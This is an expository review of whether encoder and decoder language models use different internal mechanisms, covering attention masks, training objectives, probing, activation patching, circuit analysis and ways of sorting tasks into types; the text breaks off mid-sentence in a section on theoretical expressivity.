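# Do Encoder and Decoder Language Models Use Different Internal Mechanisms for Different Kinds of Task?

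## What it would mean for two architectures to use different mechanisms

Encoder and decoder language models are the two main families of transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language software. An encoder, such as BERT, processes a whole text at once, so its internal representation of each word can depend on the words before and after it. A decoder, such as GPT, works from left to right, so its representation of a word can depend only on that word and the ones before it. Engineers have mostly used encoders to classify, tag and search text and decoders to write it, although large decoders now also do much of the classifying and searching.

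Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what goes on inside neural networks, do not yet know whether encoders and decoders also use different internal computations for different kinds of task. The question is hard to answer because "different computations" can mean several things, and because released encoders and decoders differ in many ways besides their reading direction.

### From tokens to activations

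A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. It adds a second vector that marks the token's position, so that word order can affect the output. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design in a translation model whose vectors each had 512 entries. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block.

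The attention block moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that run in parallel. For token $i$, a head computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for every token $j$ and outputs the weighted sum

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where $x_j$ is the current vector at position $j$ and $W_{OV}$ is a learned matrix that determines what the head copies across. To get the weights, the head turns $x_i$ into a query and $x_j$ into a key by means of two more learned matrices, takes the dot product of query and key, and divides it by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key. A softmax then converts the scores for all $j$ into positive weights that add up to one.

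The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting value (the original model set negative values to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Researchers call the intermediate values "neurons", and the original model had 2,048 of them per token in each layer.

Both blocks add their output to the vector that came in. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls the running total the residual stream, which every head and feed-forward block reads from and writes to. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Because the stream is a sum, each score is also a sum (normalisation aside), with one term for each head and each feed-forward block, so it makes sense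 to ask what a single head contributed to a single answer. All these intermediate numbers are called activations.

### Attention masks, training objectives and the three model types

Everything up to this point is the same in an encoder and a decoder. They differ in the attention mask, the rule for which tokens a token may attend to. An encoder's mask is bidirectional, so the sum above runs over every position. In the sentence "The bank was muddy", for example, each token can draw on the words after it. A decoder's mask is causal, so the model sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives those tokens zero weight. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced the T5 model, also describes a prefix mask, which is bidirectional over an opening stretch of text and causal after it.

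| Token | Bidirectional mask (encoder) | Causal mask (decoder) | Prefix mask, with "The bank" as prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | all four words | The | The, bank |
| bank | all four words | The, bank | The, bank |
| was | all four words | The, bank, was | The, bank, was |
| muddy | all four words | all four words | all four words |

An encoder can use a later word, such as "muddy", to build a vector for "bank" that already carries the riverside sense. A decoder cannot do this at any layer, however large it is, and has to work out the sense at the position of "muddy" or later. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) formally treats a decoder as an encoder without the terms for later positions, and theorists have proved results about how this restriction limits decoders.

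The mask is a setting, not part of the weights. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) fine-tunes Gemma, a family of models trained with a causal mask, under both causal and bidirectional masks. *Unified Language Model Pre-training for Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2019) trains a single model with left-to-right, bidirectional and mixed masks.

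The families also differ in training objective, meaning what the model learns to predict. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, set out both objectives as quantities to minimise. For a decoder, causal language modelling minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

and for an encoder, masked language modelling minimises

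$$-\sum_{i\in M}\log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

where $M$ is a random set of positions and $\tilde{x}$ is the text with those positions blanked out. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) has a convenient example, "The early bird catches the worm", with "early" and "worm" hidden. An encoder has to restore the two missing words from the four that remain. A decoder trained on the same sentence predicts every word from the words to its left, so it gets a training signal at nearly every position but never has the right-hand context to work with.

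In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) hid 15% of the tokens because each word in a bidirectional network of several layers could otherwise indirectly "see itself", which would make predicting it trivial. A bidirectional attention mask therefore rules out ordinary next-word training, but a causal model can still be trained to fill in blanks, using only the left context. The attention mask and training objective are usually paired, but experimenters can vary them separately to some extent.

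Encoder-decoder models contain both kinds of stack. In the 2017 translation model, for example, the encoder processed the source sentence under a bidirectional mask. The decoder wrote the translation under a causal mask, and each of its layers had an extra attention block that drew on the encoder's output. The names "encoder" and "decoder" are not ideal, because BERT-style models also "decode" vectors into words during training, as Raschka points out in *Understanding Encoder And Decoder LLMs*. However, they do not write text one token at a time, with each new token conditioned on the ones already written.

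### Statistics, location and computation

The claim that encoders and decoders work differently inside could mean that their activations have different statistics, that they perform the same computation in different layers or components, or that they perform different computations. These three possibilities are easy to confuse, but they require quite different evidence.

A difference in statistics is the easiest kind to establish. One can run both models on the same text and compare summary numbers such as attention entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention, or activation sparsity, the share of values at or near zero. But these numbers can differ even when the computation is the same. Suppose a head attends equally to every token the mask allows in "The bank was muddy". Under a bidirectional mask, the entropy at each token is $\ln 4$, about 1.39. Under a causal mask,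 the four tokens have entropies of 0, 0.69, 1.10 and 1.39, an average of 0.79. The head averages over all visible tokens in both cases, so the mask accounts for the whole difference.

Ferrando and colleagues give the example of a linear network $f(x) = xW_1W_2$. Rotating its middle activations by a matrix $O$ and undoing the rotation at the next step gives $f(x) = xW_1OO^{-1}W_2$. The output is unchanged, but the intermediate values, and the share of them near zero, may be very different. This doesn't work for feed-forward neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each value separately, so sparsity there is somewhat more meaningful. Singh (2026), in the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal*, notes that attention weights also do not reliably identify the algorithm a model implements.

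A claim about location requires a way to tell which information is present where. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations at one layer. If $h_\ell$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$, a linear probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh_\ell + b)$. Training changes only $W$ and $b$, and the language model stays fixed. Researchers have used probes on each layer of BERT and found parts of speech and syntactic dependencies earlier in the network than semantic roles and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). If the same properties became readable in the same order in a decoder, but several layers later, that would suggest a shift in location.

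A difference in probing results would only suggest that two architectures use different mechanisms. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may never use it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions that some of this information may be "leftover" from earlier processing. In experiments with synthetic data, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise irrelevant to the model's task. Models with smaller representations picked up less of this irrelevant information, so a difference in probe accuracy between two models can come from representation size alone. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews other shortcomings of the method, including the concern that a probe's accuracy may partly reflect what the probe learned in its own training.

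To show that a model uses something, one has to change it and see what happens. This is an intervention, and its commonest form is activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, copies the output of one component $c$ from one run into the other, and lets the rest of the network carry on from there. The effect of the component is

$$\text{diff}\big(f(x),\; f(x \mid \text{do}(f^c(x) = \tilde{h}))\big)$$

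where $\tilde{h}$ is the copied activation and diff is some measure of distance between outputs, such as the change in the probability of the right answer. In an illustration by Ferrando and colleagues, copying one feed-forward output flips the model's prediction from "Italy" to "France". Instead of copying, one can set the activation to zero, to an average or to a noisy version of itself, and the choice matters. Zeros and noise may push the network into states it never meets in normal use. Later components sometimes also compensate for the damage, and then an important component looks idle.

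With enough interventions, researchers can isolate a circuit, which *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) defines as the path through a model's components that computes some behaviour. Circuits are the most direct evidence about computation, but they can differ in size even between networks of the same design that do the same task perfectly. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 small recurrent networks (an older, non-transformer design) that all learned to track, with 100% accuracy, whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A set of units counted as a circuit if swapping in their values from a different input carried over that input's odd-or-even value with a success rate above 90%. The smallest such set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Some of this variation comes from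 the cut-off, since a set that just misses 90% does not count.

One way to decide whether two circuits compute differently is to compare how their predictions change when each is altered. Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, does this for a clear-cut case, addition modulo $p$. A lookup table and a general rule can give identical predictions for every pair of numbers, but a single entry in the table can be changed without affecting the rest, whereas changing the rule alters many predictions together. He counts $p^2(p-1)$ independent ways in which the predictions can change for the table and $p-1$ for the rule, which is 294 against 6 when $p = 7$. Interventions can therefore distinguish the two even though accuracy tests can't. However, his method only checks mechanisms that the researcher has specified beforehand and does not discover them.

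Networks trained on modular addition also show that whether two mechanisms count as different can depend on the level of description. Earlier researchers had found that different training settings led to different circuits. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that these circuits are all versions of one strategy, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, and that this strategy recurs across architectures and training runs. Both descriptions can be correct, so the claim that two networks compute differently is incomplete without a level of detail.

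Causal abstraction offers a workable standard. A simple program is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the program has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats two models as sharing an interpretation when one program abstracts both, and trains networks with different numbers of layers and heads to implement the same known program. By this standard, if one program fits both an encoder and a decoder but its variables correspond to activations in different layers, the models differ in where they do the computation. If no single program at the chosen level of detail fits both, the models do different computations.

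### Different for different kinds of task

Establishing that encoders and decoders compute differently would not answer the question in the title, which is also about whether the difference depends on the kind of task. Statisticians call this dependence an architecture-by-task interaction. The numbers below are invented and could stand for any measure, such as the points of accuracy a model loses when an experimenter removes a set of heads.

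| | Task A | Task B | Change from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| Decoder, no interaction | 30 | 40 | +10 |
| Decoder, interaction | 30 | 15 | −15 |

If the decoder scores 30 and 40, the architectures differ by 20 points on both tasks, and the tasks differ by 10 points in both architectures. The interaction is the decoder's change between tasks minus the encoder's, $10 - 10 = 0$, so the difference between the architectures does not depend on the task. If the decoder scores 30 and 15, the interaction is $-15 - 10 = -25$, and the difference does depend on the task. A study of one task in both architectures, or of many tasks in one architecture, cannot detect this.

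Interactions are noisy, with a standard error of $2s$ if each of the four scores has an independent standard error of $s$. Some interactions also depend on the scale. Going from 10 to 20 doubles a score, while going from 30 to 40 raises it by a third, so the "no interaction" rows do interact if changes are measured as ratios. This matters in practice because measures like entropy and sparsity have no obviously right scale. An interaction is safer when one model's score rises from 10 to 20 and the other's falls from 30 to 15, because the scores move in opposite directions on any scale that preserves order.

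In the T5 experiments, the effect of architecture on performance depended on the task. With model size and training objective fixed, changing only the input mask from causal to bidirectional raised the average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, by about 7 points (from 74.70 to 81.82). It raised the score on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, by about 18 (from 61.14 to 78.94). Chance is an unlikely explanation, since for most tasks the standard deviation between repeated runs of the baseline model was under 1% of its score. But the difference in scores doesn't establish a difference in mechanism, because the same circuit might work better with more context, especially when the answer lies somewhere in a long passage.

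### Rival explanations

When a released encoder and a released decoder differ on some measure, the mask is only one candidate cause. The others are mostly mundane.

- Size. Recent decoders are often far larger than typical encoders. Matching sizes is not always possible either: *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* points out that an encoder-decoder with $L$ layers in each half has about as many parameters as a single stack of $2L$ layers, but costs about as much to run as a stack of $L$.
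- Training data. BERT learned from about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, and many later models learned from hundreds of times as much text of other kinds.
- Training objective. It normally changes along with the mask, even in the matched pairs of Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, which share everything else.
- Tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. If one model stores a word at a single position and the other spreads it over three, "the activation for this word" does not refer to comparable things.
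- Random seed. Two networks with the same design and data can end up with different circuits, so one encoder and one decoder are a sample of one each.
- Prompt length. BERT can take a pair of sentences as they stand. A decoder often needs labels, instructions or examples around them, and the extra tokens change any measure that depends on length.
- How the experimenter reads out the answer. BERT's classifier uses a special token at the start of the text, where a decoder would have seen nothing yet. Decoders give their answer at the last position, and other studies average over all positions.

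BERT and the original GPT differ in several ways besides the mask. Devlin and colleagues made the smaller BERT the same size as GPT so that the two could be compared, and called their architectures nearly identical apart from the mask. But BERT also had a different training objective, an additional task of judging whether one sentence follows another, and a different way of reading out an answer. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues control for far more, using models of equal size trained on the same samples in the same order, but they fine-tune every model with a bidirectional mask. They therefore measure the lasting effect of how a model was first trained, not the effect of running it with a causal mask.

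Research methods also differ between the two families. Much of the probing literature is about BERT and its relatives, while Ferrando and colleagues focus on decoders in their survey of interventions and known circuits. Anyone who compares published accounts of encoders with those of decoders is therefore partly comparing results from probing with results from patching.

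## How studies sort tasks into types

How researchers sort tasks into types can affect whether they find an architecture-by-task interaction. Suppose one type consists of long questions with one-word answers and another consists of short requests for prose. If an encoder and a decoder differ more on one type than on the other, the cause could be the length of the text or the form of the answer. Researchers have sorted tasks by human ability, by benchmark, by statistical patterns in scores, by single differences between sentences, and by where in the text the useful information lies.

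### Labels taken from human abilities

The simplest approach is to name categories after things people do. In *Neural Activation Patterns Across Language Model Architectures*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) compare BERT with five decoders on twelve such categories: factual questions, creative writing, mathematical reasoning, emotional content, technical code, philosophical queries, conversational chat, logical puzzles, scientific explanations, language tasks, instruction following and commonsense reasoning. Each category has two prompts. For example, "What is the capital of France?" is a factual question and "Describe a magical forest" is creative writing. The scheme assumes that a model processes prompts similarly if they share a label and differently if they don't.

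The labels describe topics. Whether they also describe computations is an open question, and the prompts give reason to doubt it. One of the logical puzzles begins "A bat and ball cost $1.10". In the well-known full version, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so if the ball costs $x$ dollars, $2x + 1 = 1.10$. This equation has the same form as one of the mathematical prompts, "Solve: 2x + 7 = 19". The other mathematical prompt, about the distance a train covers, needs only a single multiplication, so the first has more in common with the logical puzzle. Similarly, the capital of France is a factual question and the plural of "child" is a language task, but a model could answer each by recalling one memorised word.

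Length and vocabulary also vary with the category. "Explain photosynthesis" has two words and the question about the train has eleven. A category can score higher on attention entropy just because its prompts are longer. The mathematical prompts are full of digits and symbols, which tokenizers often split into short pieces. Two prompts per category are too few to compare prompts of equal length across categories, which would be possible with fifty of assorted lengths. Some of the prompts, as printed, are not complete tasks. "If all roses are flowers" breaks off before any question, and "I'm feeling really sad today" doesn't ask for anything.

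Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi say that cognitive science literature validates the categories and that the prompts have consistent complexity, but they do not describe a test of either claim. The works they cite for individual categories include a mathematics dataset for AI systems and evaluations of code generation and commonsense reasoning, none of which are studies of human cognition. Giving the plural of "child" also seems less complex than solving the bat-and-ball puzzle, which many adults get wrong.

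A better-validated list of tasks would not by itself justify the word "cognitive". Psychologists treat some abilities as distinct partly because people can score well on one and poorly on another, and because a brain injury can damage one while sparing the other. That evidence is about people, and a language model might answer arithmetic questions and questions about capitals by the same kind of recall, or use several unrelated methods within arithmetic. The word "cognitive" can reasonably describe where a test came from, but applying it to the model requires evidence from the model.

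The distinction between formal and functional linguistic competence has a firmer basis in human evidence. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) defines formal competence as knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, such as the agreement between "keys" and "are" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". Functional competence is the use of language to do things in the world, which draws on reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. The paper bases the distinction largely on neuroscience findings that the brain areas that process language are mostly separate from those people use for tasks such as arithmetic or logic.

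If the distinction holds, damaging a model's machinery for grammar should have a different effect from damaging its machinery for reasoning, which researchers can test. But the two categories are hard to compare cleanly. Any functional test in words also requires formal skill, because a model has to parse a puzzle to solve it. Some items belong to both categories. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", working out what "it" refers to is a question about pronouns, but the answer depends on knowing about trophies and suitcases. Researchers also tend to measure formal skill with pairs of short sentences and functional skill with questions and answers. If the difference between encoders and decoders depends on which skill is tested, the cause could therefore be the format of the tests.

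In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) sort tasks with a procedure from neuroscience rather than a list of abilities. The exact position of the brain's language areas varies between people, so neuroscientists locate them in each participant with a short test called a localiser. The participant reads sentences and lists of made-up words, and the areas that respond more strongly to the sentences count as language areas. Applied to a language model, the same test compares each unit's activation on the two kinds of text and selects the units with the largest difference. The paper's test for reasoning compares hard and easy arithmetic problems, and its test for social inference compares stories in which someone holds a false belief with stories in which a photograph is out of date.

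The social contrast is rather well designed, because both kinds of story involve a representation that no longer matches the facts, but only one involves a mind. The other contrasts are less well controlled. Sentences and lists of made-up words differ in grammar and meaning, but also in predictability and in the number of tokens per word, since a tokenizer usually splits an invented word into several pieces. Harder sums tend to have longer numbers. In addition, a rule that keeps the most responsive units will select some for any contrast, even a meaningless one. Studies therefore need to remove the selected units and compare the damage with that from removing random units. When AlKhamissi and colleagues did this, they found more consistent evidence across models for units specialised for language than for units specialised for reasoning or social inference.

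Localisers make it easier to compare architectures because they only require the model to process text. The experimenter doesn't have to decide how an encoder should give its answer, but must still choose the positions at which to record activations.

### Benchmark families and patterns in scores

Engineers more often sort tasks by the benchmark they belong to. Common families are classification, in which a model labels a text; retrieval, in which it ranks documents by relevance to a query; and generation, in which it writes text. This sorting makes sense for choosing a model, but using it to classify mechanisms assumes that tasks with the same form of output need similar processing. Judging whether a sentence is grammatical and judging whether a tweet is angry are both classification, yet they may need different processing.

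Results can point in opposite directions even within one family of tasks. GLUE, for example, includes tests of whether one sentence follows from another and tests of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Both require a model to label a pair of sentences. In *Encoder vs Decoder*, Nielsen, Enevoldsen and Schneider-Kamp (2024) describe an earlier comparison in which a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 did better than encoders on the first kind of test and worse on the second. They add that the comparison used only 25 examples for each class, so it is weak evidence of the size of the difference.

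In Nielsen and colleagues' study, many other things change from one task family to another. They extended ScandEval, a benchmark originally for encoders, to cover decoders and eight Germanic languages. It has four task families: named-entity recognition (finding the people, places and organisations in a text), sentiment classification, linguistic acceptability (whether a sentence is grammatical) and extractive question answering (answering from a given passage). The decoders got a prompt with a few solved examples followed by the new case.

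| Family | What the decoder has to write | Solved examples in the prompt | Approximate prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named-entity recognition | a structured list of entities, sorted by type | 8 | 1,000 tokens |
| Sentiment classification | "positive", "neutral" or "negative" | 12 | 1,000 tokens |
| Linguistic acceptability | "yes" or "no" | 12 | 1,000 tokens |
| Question answering | a few words from the passage | 4 (2 for Norwegian) | 2,000 tokens |

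The prompts for question answering are about twice as long as the others and contain the fewest examples. Nielsen and colleagues found that replacing "Answer" with "Answer in max 3 words" in the prompt greatly improved the question-answering results, because many instruction-tuned models had been starting their answers with unnecessary phrases such as "The answer is". The change presumably did not affect how well the models understood the passages. For the named-entity task, the experimenters restricted the decoders' output to a valid format so that familiarity with the format would not affect the scores.

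The encoders did not receive these prompts. They were trained on 1,024 examples from each dataset, which changed their weights, while the decoders' weights stayed fixed. Nielsen and colleagues treat the examples in the prompt as analogous to training examples and cite theoretical work in support. This is a sensible basis for choosing which model to use in practice, but a study of mechanisms would be comparing a network altered for the task with one that has to infer the task from its input, which requires mechanisms of its own. Any mechanism for reading solved examples would appear only in the decoder, whatever the task family.

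Statistical groupings avoid the need to decide in advance which tasks belong together. The researcher collects scores from many models and looks for tasks on which the same models do well. Factor analysis, a common method, describes the score of model $m$ on task $k$ as

$$s_{mk} = \mu_k + \sum_f \lambda_{kf}\, z_{mf} + \varepsilon_{mk}$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average score on the task, $z_{mf}$ is the model's level on an unobserved ability $f$, $\lambda_{kf}$ is how strongly the task depends on that ability, and $\varepsilon_{mk}$ is what remains. Tasks that depend strongly on the same $f$ form a group. In *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues applied this approach to 29 models and 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

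A shared factor is a pattern in scores across models, though, and doesn't show that any one model uses the same mechanism for those tasks. Larger models tend to be better at both arithmetic and translation, so scores on the two will rise together even if no component takes part in both. The groups also depend on which models are in the sample. If it contains only decoders, the groups may not apply to encoders. If it contains both architectures, and encoders do well on tasks A and B while decoders do well on C and D, the analysis will tend to group A with B and C with D. Anyone who then tests for an interaction between architecture and task group on the same scores will find one, because the architectures helped to define the groups. A fair test would derive the groups from one set of models and look for the interaction in another.

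Nielsen and colleagues use a related technique to group models instead of tasks. They apply UMAP to the models' scores on the four task families. UMAP turns long lists of numbers into points on a two-dimensional map while trying to keep similar items close together. On this map, encoders and decoders follow different paths from weak to strong. This can suggest that the two architectures have different profiles of strengths, but the study still uses the four task categories that the benchmark's designers chose.

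### Sentence pairs that differ in one feature

A much stricter way to define a task is to write pairs of texts that are identical except for one feature. BLiMP, a collection of English grammar tests that Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues introduced in 2020, has 67 sets of such pairs. A typical pair would be "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". Topic, length and all but one word stay the same, so they can't explain a difference in the model's response. The pairs also suit activation patching, which works best when matching words are in the same positions.

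Interpretability researchers have built some of their standard tasks this way. In indirect object identification, the model reads a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Replacing the second "John" with "Anna" keeps the topic and grammar the same but removes the repetition that rules out "John" as the answer. Any resulting change inside the model is then likely to be related to the repeated name.

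Even a perfect pair gives a slightly different experiment in each architecture. In a decoder, the activations at positions before the changed word are identical in both runs, because those positions can't attend to it. In an encoder, the changed word can alter the activations at every position. The attention mask alone would therefore make a count of altered activations differ between the architectures. The information available to the model can also differ. When choosing between "key" and "keys" in "The ___ to the cabinet are rusty", an encoder can use the verb, but a decoder can't because the verb comes after the blank. Both can use the noun if the choice is between "is" and "are" instead.

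A set of pairs also tests something narrower than what most people mean by a type of task. One set tests agreement across a phrase and another tests repeated names, but it takes further evidence to show that the first represents "syntax" or the second "reasoning". A set may not even test its intended feature reliably. If the noun nearest the verb always has the same number as the subject, a model can pass an agreement test by matching the verb to that noun without finding the subject. "The keys to the cabinet" prevents this by putting a singular noun between the plural subject and the verb.

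Researchers can use narrow tasks to discover which behaviours belong in the same category. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* compares the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 with the circuit for a question about the colours of objects. The two tasks look unrelated, but about 78% of the attention heads in their circuits were the same. Categories based on this kind of overlap would match types of computation much more closely than categories based on topic. However, they would require a circuit analysis of each task in each architecture, since tasks that share heads in a decoder may not share them in an encoder.

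### The entropy gap

None of these schemes sorts tasks by the one thing that is certain to matter for an attention mask, which is whether useful information comes later in the text. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, do this explicitly. They study decoders that other researchers had converted into masked diffusion models, which have bidirectional attention and write by filling in masked tokens over several steps. To decide which tasks depend on later context, they define the entropy gap for a token $x_t$ as

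$$\Delta H = H(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - H(x_t \mid x_{\setminus t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text before the token and $x_{\setminus t}$ is all of the text except the token. $H$ is the entropy of a model's prediction, $-\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v)$ over the possible tokens $v$. It is zero when the model is certain and grows as the model spreads probability more evenly across tokens. Attention entropy uses the same formula, but $H$ measures uncertainty about a token rather than the spread of attention. If the gap is positive, later text reduces the uncertainty, and Kong and colleagues call the task global. If the gap is zero or negative, they call the task causal, meaning that the earlier text is enough.

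One of their tasks is Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 2, 3 and 7 and the target is 17. Leaving brackets aside, four expressions work: 2×7+3, 7×2+3, 3+2×7 and 3+7×2. A predictor that knows this and considers all four equally likely will expect the expression to start with 3 with probability 1/2, and with 2 or 7 with probability 1/4 each. Its uncertainty is

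$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\ln 4 + \tfrac{1}{4}\ln 4 \approx 1.04$$

When the predictor is also given the rest of the expression, "×7+3", 2 is the only number that fits, so the uncertainty falls to 0 and the gap is 1.04. In "John gave a drink to ___.", only a full stop follows the blank. If the predictor gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and one other word 0.1, its uncertainty is about 0.33 with or without the full stop, so the gap is 0.

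Kong and colleagues use Dream in place of an ideal predictor. Dream is a masked diffusion model made from the decoder Qwen2.5-7B. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Entropy given earlier text | Entropy given all other text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1.28 | 0.86 | +0.42 (0.35 to 0.49) |
| Indirect object identification | 3.44 | 4.19 | −0.75 (−0.92 to −0.58) |

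Kong and colleagues classify two more tasks by the same rule. Greater-than, in which the model completes a range of years with a year later than the first, is causal. Semantic infilling, in which the model supplies a missing phrase between two blocks of text, is global. They then repeat the check with LLaDA, a masked diffusion model trained from scratch, and all four tasks stay in the same groups. This matters because Dream is also one of the models whose circuits they analyse, and a grouping based only on Dream might have reflected its peculiarities. However, both models are of the same general kind, so the agreement is not fully independent.

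For a perfect predictor, the expected gap equals the information that the later text adds about the token, which cannot be negative. The gap of −0.75 must therefore partly reflect how Dream handles its input. The high entropy also suggests this. If the logarithms are natural, an entropy of 3.44 corresponds to a choice among about 31 equally likely tokens, even though the earlier text leaves only one sensible name. The rule's "causal" group therefore mixes tasks whose later text adds nothing with tasks whose later text the measuring model uses badly.

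A positive gap also doesn't show that a task needs planning, although Kong and colleagues describe Countdown as a test of planning. A predictor that can't multiply can still have a positive gap if it follows the rule that each number must appear once. Without the rest of the expression, it gives 2, 3 and 7 equal probability, so its uncertainty is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. Given "×7+3", it can identify 2 by elimination, and its uncertainty falls to zero. Its gap is therefore 1.10, slightly larger than that of the predictor that can do the arithmetic. The gap measures how much the correct later text reduces uncertainty, but a model that is about to write the expression doesn't have that text yet.

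The category also applies to a particular blank in a text, not to the whole text. If the blank in the drinks example were the first "John" instead of the final "Mary", the later words would make it easy to fill and the gap would be positive. Order matters in ordinary classification too. ScandEval's prompts put the tweet first and the label last, so nothing useful follows the label and an ideal predictor has no gap. If the label came first, the gap would be large, even though the judgement about the tweet would be the same. This is partly a strength for the original question, because a causal mask makes the position of the evidence important, but it means that "global" and "causal" don't name kinds of thinking.

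The groups also differ in answer length. Indirect object identification requires one token, which the diffusion models fill in a single step, while Countdown takes 12 or 13 tokens and as many steps. Kong and colleagues report a sensitivity analysis of the number of steps, and acknowledge that it reduces the overlap between task group and answer length without removing it. They found more reorganisation of circuits on the global tasks, but with two tasks in each group, it is hard to separate the effect of later context from that of writing a longer answer.

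### Whether an encoder can do a writing task

Several of the twelve everyday categories ask for a piece of writing, which BERT as released does not produce. Given "Write a short story about a robot", it only computes vectors for the seven words. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that they measured activations and not performance. BERT never writes a story or a Python function in their comparison, so its "creative writing" measurements show how it processes a short instruction. A decoder's activations on the same seven words would also show only how it processes the instruction, until it starts generating text.

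Bidirectional attention does not by itself prevent a model from generating text. In *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, Wang and Cho (2019) generated text with BERT by repeatedly masking words and sampling replacements. Masked diffusion models normally generate text this way, starting from a text made up entirely of masks. BERT was trained with only 15% of the tokens hidden, so it had little practice with mostly masked text.

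An encoder can write if it has suitable training and a procedure for turning predictions into text, but the procedure differs from a decoder's. A decoder adds one token at a time, and its activations for earlier tokens don't change. A bidirectional model can recompute every position at each step, so a single word may have a dozen sets of activations by the time the text is complete. An experimenter comparing activations during writing has to decide which set to use. The architectures are easier to compare on a task both can do in one pass, such as choosing between two words for a blank at the end of a text, where both receive the same words as input.

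## What theory says the attention mask and training objective must change

An encoder and a decoder that receive the same words must store some of their results at different token positions. This follows from the definition of the attention mask, so it is true of every model, regardless of size or training data. Theorists have also argued that the two differ more deeply, in what they can compute and in how training changes their weights, but those arguments require further assumptions.

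### One ambiguous sentence under both masks

As with "bank" in "The bank was muddy", a decoder's vector for a word can't reflect later words at any layer. This is because the vector for position $i$ at layer $\ell$ depends only on positions 1 to $i$ in the layer below, and the same is true of every layer down to the input tokens:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = F_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)},\dots,h_i^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

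The sentences "The crane lifted its wings" and "The crane lifted its load" show what this means at each position, assuming one token per word. The first four words fit both a bird and a machine, and the last word determines which one "crane" means.

| Position | Decoder's vector | Encoder's vector |
|---|---|---|
| The | same in both sentences | can already differ |
| crane | same, so both senses remain open | can carry "bird" or "machine" |
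| lifted | same, so both kinds of lifting remain open | can carry "raised a limb" or "hoisted" |
| its | same, with at most a forecast of the next word | can reflect the actual next word |
| wings / load | differs, and can settle the earlier words | differs |

A probe for the sense of "crane" at the second position therefore cannot tell the sentences apart in any decoder, but it may succeed in an encoder. The failure in the decoder does not show that the meaning is absent from the model. At "wings", an attention head can combine the vector for "crane" with the one for "wings", which makes the bird sense available to later tokens.

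Encoders and decoders can also resolve ambiguity in a different order. In an encoder's first layer, the "crane" position can pick up the bird sense from "wings", and in the second layer, the "lifted" position can use that result. In a decoder, the vectors for "crane" and "lifted" stay ambiguous because they can't attend to "wings", which comes later, so the last position has to resolve both. Repeating the sentence in the prompt can change where the decoder resolves the ambiguity, because the second "crane" can attend to the first "wings".

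### A task that requires re-reading

A decoder can often make up for its fixed early vectors by doing more computation at the end of the text. Ewer, Chae and colleagues (2025) argue in *ENTP* that this is sometimes not enough. They separate the attention mask from the training objective, which usually change together, by studying a model with bidirectional attention and the decoder's objective. To predict each new token, the model runs an encoder over the whole text so far and uses the output at the last position. It then adds the token and recomputes every vector.

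With a single layer, the mask doesn't change the output at the last position, which attends to the original token vectors either way. With two or more layers, Ewer and colleagues prove that each architecture can compute some functions that the other cannot match exactly. However, their proofs allow any vector as an input token, whereas real models have a finite vocabulary, and practical uses don't require an exact match. An encoder can approximate a decoder by using extra entries in its queries and keys to make the scores for later tokens strongly negative, which has the same effect as a causal mask.

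Imitation in the other direction seems to be harder. The example is a counting task, Count3:

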